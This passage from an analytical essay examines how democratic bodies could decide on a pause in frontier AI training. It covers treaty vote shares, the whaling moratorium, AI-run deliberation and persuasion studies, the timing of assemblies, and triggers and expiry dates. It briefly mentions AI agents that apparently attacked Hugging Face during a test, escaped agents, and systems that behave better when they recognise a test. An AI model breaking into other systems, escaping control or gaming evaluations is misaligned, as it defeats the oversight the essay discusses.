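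Under the main text, the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree. Under the appendix, it might need none of them, because companies may own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would own the other 77%, and the American share of the votes would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. The result would be the same before the project had sold any of the 23%. This assumes that shares without votes are excluded from the total and that the reserved 10% can vote, but the draft makes neither clear.

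The main text also proposes physical checks for the founders. Each founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model, which could be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders agreed. These checks could protect a small founder better than its votes would, unless the United States secretly built a second system.

Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks the US government would probably reject anything much more equal. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States began with about 61% of the votes in 1964, and a permanent agreement in 1973 capped each member's share at 40%. Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms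 due within five years of AGI or by 2045. But a government that already controlled superintelligence might see no reason to give up its majority.

### Geneva and Shenzhen

Governments have not agreed on any international limit on training frontier AI. In July 2026 the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where every government had an equal seat, according to IT-Online. Shortly before it opened, Finlay, who co-led a session there, described June's G7 summit as a table set for heads of state and technology executives, with the rest of the world looking on. But the Dialogue can't make binding rules, so an equal seat there gives a small country little power.

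Before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building up technical skills and resources first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that a vote among governments could come out differently from a vote among people, although the submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they don't show what the public thinks.

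The United States opposes global rules on AI. It voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and in September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. President Trump again opposed global regulation at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its report is consistent with earlier US statements.

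Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the U.S. government promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese government said "in November 2026" and called them the AI Dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

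Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations, which would be a much weaker promise. The agreement goes further than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not mention any limit on training. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

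Any agreement between Trump and Xi may depend on them personally. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump telling Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office.

The United States can also restrain Chinese AI without any agreement. Three days before the meeting, it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed. Control of a scarce input such as chips can give a country more power than its vote in any international body.

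### The whaling moratorium

States have voted for a global pause before, on whaling. A 1946 convention created the International Whaling Commission to manage whale hunting. Any government could join, whether or not its people hunted whales, and each member had one vote. Changing the catch limits required three quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. A member that objected within 90 days did not have to obey the change.

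In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but the International Whaling Commission refused. Supporters of a halt then worked to change who voted. The commission grew from about 15 members in the early 1970s to 39 by 1982, and most of the new members did not hunt whales. Campaigners had encouraged many of them to join and, by some accounts, had paid some of their fees.

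On 23 July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The 25 votes in favour were 78% of those cast. The proposal would have failed if two of the abstaining countries had voted no. The commission's scientific committee had not recommended a halt for every species.

The commission promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits, but the moratorium is still in force. The scientists devised a cautious way of setting catch limits, which the commission accepted in principle in 1994, but members have never agreed on the inspections and other rules that would go with it. The three-quarters rule, which had protected the whaling countries before 1982, has since helped preserve the moratorium, because just over a quarter of the votes can keep it in place.

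Japan then recruited members too. From the 1990s, several small Caribbean, African and Pacific countries that received Japanese aid joined and voted with it, though Japan denied buying their votes. In 2006 the pro-whaling side passed, by 33 votes to 32, a resolution calling the moratorium unnecessary, but lifting the moratorium required three quarters of the votes.

Four other countries (Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union) used their right to object after the 1982 vote, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its own after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters, but kept hunting under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exemption. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined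 in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters.

Even with these gaps, whalers kill far fewer whales than they did in 1982, and several populations have grown. A pause on AI could not work with the same gaps. Minke whales survive as a species even though Norway kills several hundred a year, but a single country that trained an uncontrollable system could defeat the purpose of a pause.

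By 1982 whaling was also a small and shrinking industry, and most of the countries that voted to stop it gave up nothing. Far more countries would lose something from a halt to AI. The threat to Japan's fishing rights worked because Japan needed access to American waters, but it is hard to think of a threat that would work as well on the United States.

A body that regulated AI by equal votes could avoid a contest to recruit members by including every country from the start, as the UN General Assembly does. The countries with the leading laboratories would then be a small minority, and they would probably insist on a right to object or leave as a condition of joining.

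## Does AI improve these procedures or help someone capture them?

A worldwide consultation on halting AI training could draw millions of comments, far more than any staff could read. AI systems could read them all, but the companies that build the best systems would also lose the most from a halt.

### What the tools can do

On Polis, an online platform, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software maps who tends to agree with whom. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can summarise longer comments and interview people. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used one to hold more than 90 spoken interviews of about 45 minutes each in two days. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that check facts, point out contradictions and help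 people build arguments.

Public debate favours people who already know its vocabulary. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, suggests that AI could put official documents into plain language and help people turn everyday experience into an argument. This could be useful in a citizens' assembly on AI, where much of the evidence is technical. But an AI assistant can also change a person's argument while helping to phrase it.

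None of this saves participants much time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. Each representative has to predict the views of the person it represents. In Fulay and colleagues' study, a model given people's interviews predicted their positions on three policies with 82% accuracy. If all the errors favoured one side, a majority as large as 67% could appear to be a minority.

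### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known tool for drafting common statements, the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

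About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements that combine their opinions, and another predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The program counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top drafts. The members rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner in writing. The models use the criticism to write new drafts, and the group votes again.

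In 75 groups, one member wrote a statement to compete with the AI's and could earn a bonus if the others preferred it. The others chose the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39% after AI mediation. Groups did not move closer together when members only read one another's opinions, without a mediator.

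Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements, the same as the minority's average share of members, and 36% in its statements after the criticism. But members' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly met for only three hours in total and heard no experts. The machine can't check facts, so if most members believed a false claim about an AI safety test, the final statement could repeat it.

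A statement that many people accept may be too vague to act on. Suppose five people discuss a halt, and the machine has three drafts.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Continue training" | "Put safety first" | "Pause training" |
| 2 | "Pause training" | "Put safety first" | "Continue training" |
| 1 | "Put safety first" | "Continue training" | "Pause training" |

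"Put safety first" beats each of the others by three votes to two. Everyone can accept it, but it leaves open whether a government should halt training, so whoever interprets it would make that decision.

Critics have questioned the aim as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted discussion organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, goal and counting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the models' opacity can undermine the legitimacy of their output. They also note that a designer could change the counting rule to give minorities more weight. That may be fairer on some questions, but it would give the designer a good deal of influence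 over what a group appears to agree on. No independent team seems to have repeated the main experiments yet.

### Can AI help losers accept a decision?

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's acceptance of a decision as legitimate even though they oppose it. Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could strengthen this acceptance among 181 Americans. The proposals included a minimum wage of $30 an hour and the use of race and gender in hiring. About half the participants first talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display that placed interviewees by their predicted support for each proposal, and could listen to recordings of the interviewees describing their experiences. All participants then learned that the decision had gone against them.

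The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, and understanding of how it was reached by 0.77. Its effect on people's willingness to abide by the result was smaller, at 0.34, and statistically uncertain. The interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on their trust. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, the display may help least with people who have campaigned for or against a pause for years.

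The participants who saw no display learned almost nothing except the result, so even a simple written explanation might have produced some of the gain. More worryingly, a government could use such a display to win acceptance for a decision it had rigged. The researchers had invented the results, because people examine fairness most closely when they lose, and they chose which interviewees to show so that their average support matched the invented result. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but hearing their own genuine recording in the display reassured them.

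### Should others be able to repeat the calculation?

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, argues that organisers should be cautious about using language models when the stakes are high. A model's output depends on a calculation with up to trillions of internal values. Citizens can't realistically repeat that calculation, which Grossi thinks makes the process hard to justify to the people it affects. He would often prefer a simpler algorithm even if its results were somewhat worse, but would allow language models for uses such as translation.

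One such algorithm picks a small set of statements to represent a large group. Each person who approves of *m* of the chosen statements adds

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*

to the set's score, and the set with the highest score wins. Suppose 70 people approve only of statements for continuing AI training, 30 approve only of statements for pausing it, and there is room for three. Three statements for continuing would score 70 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 128. Two for continuing and one for pausing would score 70 × 1.5 + 30, or 135, so the minority gets a statement. Anyone with the list of approvals can check this with a calculator.

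A reproducible algorithm may still be unfair. Participants in Polis see only some of the statements, and Grossi explains that the software fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement. This attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. But critics can see this step and propose a better one, and it is much harder to do that for a fault inside a language model.

Nobody can repeat a human note-taker's thinking either. People accept a human summary partly because those who were in the room can correct it, and the Habermas Machine allows this too. This safeguard works for five people who can read one another's paragraphs, but it is much weaker for a million who have each read only their own comment, so Grossi's argument is strongest for mass consultations.

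### Out-arguing the experts

People can also use AI to try to change the opinions these tools collect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with AI about a neutral subject.

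| Persuader | Average shift compared with neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

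AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when claims were false.

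In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity. Most of these effects faded. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months.

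### What this means for a referendum or an assembly

Suppose 55% of 30 million voters intend to support a pause. In the experiments, 48% of those who at first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI. At that rate, a campaign against the pause would need conversations with about 3 million of its supporters to erase the majority. AI could hold that many conversations, but the participants were paid, and few voters would agree to a long political chat for free. Because the effect fades, a campaign would do best to hold most of the conversations just before the vote.

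Swaying an assembly would take far fewer conversations. If 55 of its 100 members support a pause, changing six minds would reverse the result, which would take about 13 conversations at the same rate. Members might start these conversations themselves by asking a chatbot to explain the evidence. But unlike the people in the experiments, they would also hear opposing speakers and argue with one another. Organisers could provide a chatbot limited to short, slow replies, though they could hardly stop members from using another one at home.

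Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides can use the best AI systems, the companies that supply them could decide which positions the systems can be used to support. A company might let its model produce arguments against a pause but only neutral answers when users ask for arguments in favor of one. If suppliers treated both sides alike, cheap AI could help small campaigns compete with rich opponents.

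### Ballot initiatives

AI can influence which questions reach the ballot as well as how people vote on them. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI makes citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, organising signature collection and tailoring messages to individual voters. He imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretly funded AI campaign drafts a measure for mass deportations, and large numbers of fake online personas help it win 58% of the vote.

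The scenario is fictional, but part of the mechanism is plausible. A signature requirement tests whether enough people care about a question to do tedious work for it, and AI would make the test easier to pass. That would be an improvement for some campaigns. A competent AI assistant might have caught the error that invalidated the data-centre petitions in Marana, Arizona, but a lobby with no volunteers could benefit just as much from AI.

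Altman recommends watermarks that identify AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks could expose an invented neighbour or a faked recording. They would do less against an honest AI persuader, because research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

### When companies measure opinion about themselves

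An AI company that summarises public opinion on a halt to AI training can favour its own side without falsifying anything. Suppose that of 10,000 comments, 4,500 support continuing, 2,500 a pause and 3,000 a ban. The company could truthfully report either that "seven in ten oppose a ban" or that "most people want training to stop, at least for now". It could also favour its side by choosing which follow-up questions its interviewer asks, or whether to count pauses and bans together.

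Models can also distort opinions without anyone intending it. Landemore describes an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. The models also tended to narrow the range of moral views. A summary by such a model might leave out religious reasons for opposing superintelligence, or turn them into something closer to consumer concerns.

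Bias in a model doesn't always affect what people decide. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements caused the changes of opinion in their online assembly. But the assembly's nine questions covered subjects such as Brexit and childcare, and none was about AI companies.

One safeguard is to have several models summarise the same comments, so that differences between the summaries reveal doubtful choices. Landemore favours this but concedes that a few laboratories would still control the models. Comparing summaries would probably catch one company's peculiarities, but not a bias that all the models share or an interest all the companies have in avoiding a halt.

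If organisers published the comments, the instructions given to the model and every draft, critics could repeat the analysis with other software. Interviews are harder to publish because they contain personal details that people may want kept private. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations, partly for this reason and partly because someone could use the full set to train more persuasive AI.

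Human checkers could read a random sample of comments and check how the model classified each one. If it had misclassified 2% of the 10,000 comments, a sample of 300 would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. This would catch misread comments, but not a misleading choice of headline or categories. Organisers should therefore fix the categories before the comments arrive, and let campaigners on both sides object to them. The checkers would need the original comments, since a fluent summary can look convincing even when it is wrong. Neither the AI companies nor the government should choose the checkers.

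## Can the procedures be combined, and can they act in time?

AI can process a million comments quickly, but it does little to shorten the months it takes to recruit citizens, hear evidence and pass laws. In June 2026 Amodei contrasted AI's "lightning pace" with a "slow and rickety policy apparatus", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### How long each procedure takes

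According to DemNext's *Before the Assembly*, organisers of a citizens' assembly typically need at least two months to win officials' commitment and design the process, and the lottery can take two more before the meetings begin. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė analysed 289 cases for the OECD, including six full citizens' assemblies that met for an average of 18.8 days over 47 weeks. Citizens' juries, which have about 34 members and follow the same steps more briefly, averaged 4.1 days over five weeks.

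If a government had commissioned a jury and an assembly on 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, then at average speed the jury would report in late December and the assembly in October 2027. OpenAI had already finished one pause and announced another by the end of September 2026.

| Procedure | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | Average case, with four months to set up | 5 months |
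| Citizens' assembly | Average case, with four months to set up | 15 months |
| Assembly, then referendum | Ireland on abortion, from first meeting to vote | 18 months |
| Statute | EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | Over 5 years |
| Treaty | Nuclear test ban, from the first formal talks in 1958 to its entry into force in 1963 | 5 years |

Governments can move much faster in a crisis. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on the text of the test-ban treaty in under two weeks, and the US Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases officials had earlier drafts to work from. But the House of Representatives voted on the final Patriot Act bill a day after its introduction, so few members could have read it closely.

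### Which tasks suit an assembly?

A proposal from August 2026 deals with the time problem by dividing AI decisions into four tasks and giving assemblies only some of them.

| Task | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stating values, including how much risk to accept | Citizens' assembly | It calls for judgment about shared aims, and slowness does no harm |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | Specialists | It is urgent, and some of the information may be dangerous to share |
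| Choosing an emergency response | Officials, within limits an assembly set beforehand | They can act at once, but not however they like |
| Reviewing the response | Citizens' assembly | It compares what officials did with what the public had allowed |

The division would have worked fairly well for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff needed days to trace it, and an assembly of 100 citizens could not have helped them. But an assembly that met in 2025 might have authorised a halt if a model helped someone build a weapon, and not foreseen that agents could break into another company during a test. Officials would have had to decide whether the limits covered the attack. A broader limit, such as "any serious loss of control", would cover more cases but give officials more discretion.

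Reviewers also know how events turned out. If officials halt training for a month and nothing bad happens, the halt may look needless even if it was the right choice on the evidence they had. Organisers could reduce this bias by first showing reviewers what officials knew when they decided, then telling them the outcome. A newly drawn group should do the review, since the members who set the limits would have a reason to defend them.

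A standing panel would save the months of preparation. From 2015 to 2017, Toronto's planning department had a panel of 28 randomly selected residents, Česnulaitytė reports. They trained for four days, served two-year terms and met for 11 full days. A similar panel on AI could meet within days of an incident. But lobbyists can more easily find members who serve for two years, and those members may grow friendly with the officials whose work they judge.

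### Landemore's three stages

Landemore would start with a fast procedure and let slower ones correct it. The aim is a global constitution for AI that sets out what people want the technology to do and what it must never do.

In the first stage, AI companies would consult people around the world through their chatbots and produce an interim draft within months. The results would show what most people accept and where regions disagree. In the second, participants would discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third stage would take years. Countries would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global citizens' assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene that assembly so that the companies that began the process do not end up owning it.

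She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users may not represent humanity. She argues in its defence that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. That is a fair reason to accept an imperfect start, but the correction often took more than a century.

The plan ensures that some text exists if time runs out. It also favors whoever writes the first draft, because later participants will mostly argue about what that draft already says. Companies would run that stage, which would be open to the same biases as other AI-run consultations.

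The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments can ignore with some damage to their reputation. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, but the two main treaties that turned its principles into legal obligations only came into force in 1976. Her plan also leaves open whether companies may keep training more capable models between the first stage and the last.

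### The Statement on Superintelligence

A different approach is to stop development first and decide later. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". Over 32,000 people had signed it by the time Mowshowitz discussed it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

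Even the signatories disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. The prohibition is a kind of pause, because it has conditions for ending, but those conditions might never be met.

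It is unclear how much agreement counts as a scientific consensus. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 62% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. If that majority were enough, the condition would have been met before anyone wrote the Statement. Meeting it might take decades if 95% of researchers had to put the risk below 1%.

Public support is just as hard to determine. In a poll the institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100%, but the rest do not necessarily all oppose a race. The Statement does not specify whether "public" means Americans or everyone, or whether a poll is enough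 or a vote is needed.

In a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, Tegmark suggested that companies would have to satisfy independent experts with no financial stake that their systems are safe, as drug makers do (The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*). This is workable, but a small panel is not a broad consensus, and drug regulators do not ask whether the public wants a medicine. Ball objected that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a prohibition, only an approved group could do that, and it might end up with a monopoly. Ball identified a real gap, because the prohibition could prevent the research needed to end it. Supporters could reply that researchers could learn a good deal from weaker systems, though the results might not carry over to superintelligence.

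Several signatories consider such criticism premature. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Scott Alexander defended stating a shared aim before working out a plan, and Tegmark pointed out that people could call for an end to child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". But legislators eventually had to choose an age, and whoever chooses the thresholds for AI will have more power than the signatories.

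The Statement also makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so even if both were met, somebody would still have to lift the prohibition and could refuse. It doesn't provide for restoring the prohibition if scientists change their minds, as the American biosecurity board did within months. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to show how the prohibition could work in practice, and they expect it might last for decades. The American and Chinese governments, as the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, would in effect judge whether either condition had been met.

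### Triggers and waiting periods

A trigger is an event, named in advance, that starts a restriction or procedure without a new decision. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the trigger is 10²⁵ operations, but the new department's secretary would adjust that figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A secretary who raised it tenfold could exempt many companies from the pause without ending it.

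Amodei's November plan has a different trigger, the completion of a much more capable model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the developer could still use the model for safety work during the 60-to-90-day wait that would follow, and that a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

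The actual delay would be shorter than the wait, because staff could keep working without the new model. If the model would make them *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the successor by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If a model doubles companies' speed, waiting 90 days to use it delays their work by 45 days, and waiting 14 days delays it by only 7. If the model makes them ten times as fast, the 90-day wait delays their work by 81 days. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is when regulators would need the time.

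The phrase "much more capable" weakens the trigger, because a company could release a series of small improvements without any of them setting it off. Amodei proposes that an agency set capability thresholds for blocking training or release, but he gives no figures. Compute is easier to measure than capability, although it is a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

### Who gains from an expiry date?

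Emergency powers often expire so that officials can't keep them indefinitely. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A majority of members can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60%, and none can last more than three months. A similar rule for AI training would make a halt easy to start and increasingly hard to prolong. A country more afraid of AI than of delay could instead require larger majorities to resume training.

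An ordinary law with an expiry date also shifts power. Suppose a legislature of 100 members needs 60 votes to pass, renew or repeal any law. It passes a pause on training AI models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and two years later some members have changed their minds.

| Members who still support the pause | No expiry date | Expires after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Continues | Renewed |
| 50 | Continues | Lapses |
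| 45 | Continues | Lapses |
| 35 | Repealed | Lapses |

If the pause has between 41 and 59 supporters, its survival depends only on whether it has an expiry date. An expiry date lets 41 opponents end the pause, or demand exemptions in return for renewing it, whereas without one 41 supporters can keep it in place. If a simple majority could pass and repeal laws, the date would matter only in a tie.

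Supporters may still accept an expiry date because it wins over members who would never vote for an indefinite pause. American experience suggests that this carries a real risk. Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years in 1994, then let the ban lapse in 2004, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it. Because the ban expired automatically, opponents did not have to win a vote to end it. By contrast, Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 temporary surveillance powers permanent in 2006.

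A fixed date also lets companies plan for the end of the pause. They could collect chips and data in the meantime and begin an enormous training run as soon as it ends. A legislature could prevent this by limiting how fast training runs may grow afterward.

### One combined design

Suppose a country combines the procedures to decide on a halt above 10²⁵ operations. Experts estimate the risk, an assembly proposes an acceptable level, the legislature enacts it, an agency applies it, and a separate body reviews the agency's work. The assembly alone may take 15 months, so the legislature first adopts a moderate interim limit to keep the delay from favouring either side too strongly.

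The assembly proposes that no training run may carry more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of humans losing control of the system. If companies carry out 20 runs a year at that limit, the chance of losing control at least once within ten years is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Members who find that too high could choose a limit of 1 in a million, which would lower the ten-year chance to 0.02%. Organisers would need to show members both ten-year figures before they vote.

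The legislature then writes the limit into law. It could also require a new assembly before anyone loosens the limit. *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* lists laws that require public deliberation before certain decisions. The agency tests each system and can order an immediate halt, which ends after 30 days unless the review body confirms it. The Sanders–Casar bill would give its department similar powers to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

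If AI agents escaped from a laboratory under this law, the agency could halt training that day. The expert panel would have two weeks to report on the cause, and the review body would then have two more weeks to decide whether the halt should continue. A citizens' jury could later judge whether the agency had kept within its limits. Nobody would have to decide during the emergency how much risk to accept.

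| Power | Who holds it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Legislature | Assembly members can add options |
| Supplying the evidence | Developers, the agency's inspectors and the expert panel | The review body can run its own tests |
| Choosing | Legislature, on the assembly's proposal | Voters at the next election |
| Blocking | Legislature, agency and review body | Emergency halts expire |
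| Carrying out | Agency | Review body and citizens' jury |

No single body holds all five powers. The legislature could still ignore the assembly, but only in public. Supplying evidence is the weakest point, because the agency has to compare each system with a number that nobody knows how to measure.

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent test, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, inspectors would need to see it pass about 30,000 tests in a row. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a system that recognised a test might behave better than usual. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one plan for American rules relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to develop.

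The agency would therefore have to rely on expert judgment. Suppose five of the panel's nine members put the risk of a run at 1 in 20,000 and four put it at 1 in 2,500, an eightfold gap like the one between superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament. Under the same assembly limit, the system passes if the agency uses the median estimate, 1 in 20,000, but fails if it uses the average, about 1 in 4,900. Whether training goes ahead then depends on the rule for combining estimates, which no citizen voted on.

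The burden of proof matters even more. If nobody can show whether the risk is above or below the limit, the halt continues when companies must prove it is below, and training continues when the agency must prove it is above. The burden of proof and the choice between median and average are both about how cautious to be, so the assembly could settle them when it proposes the limit. Otherwise the agency's officials will probably settle them in its testing manual.
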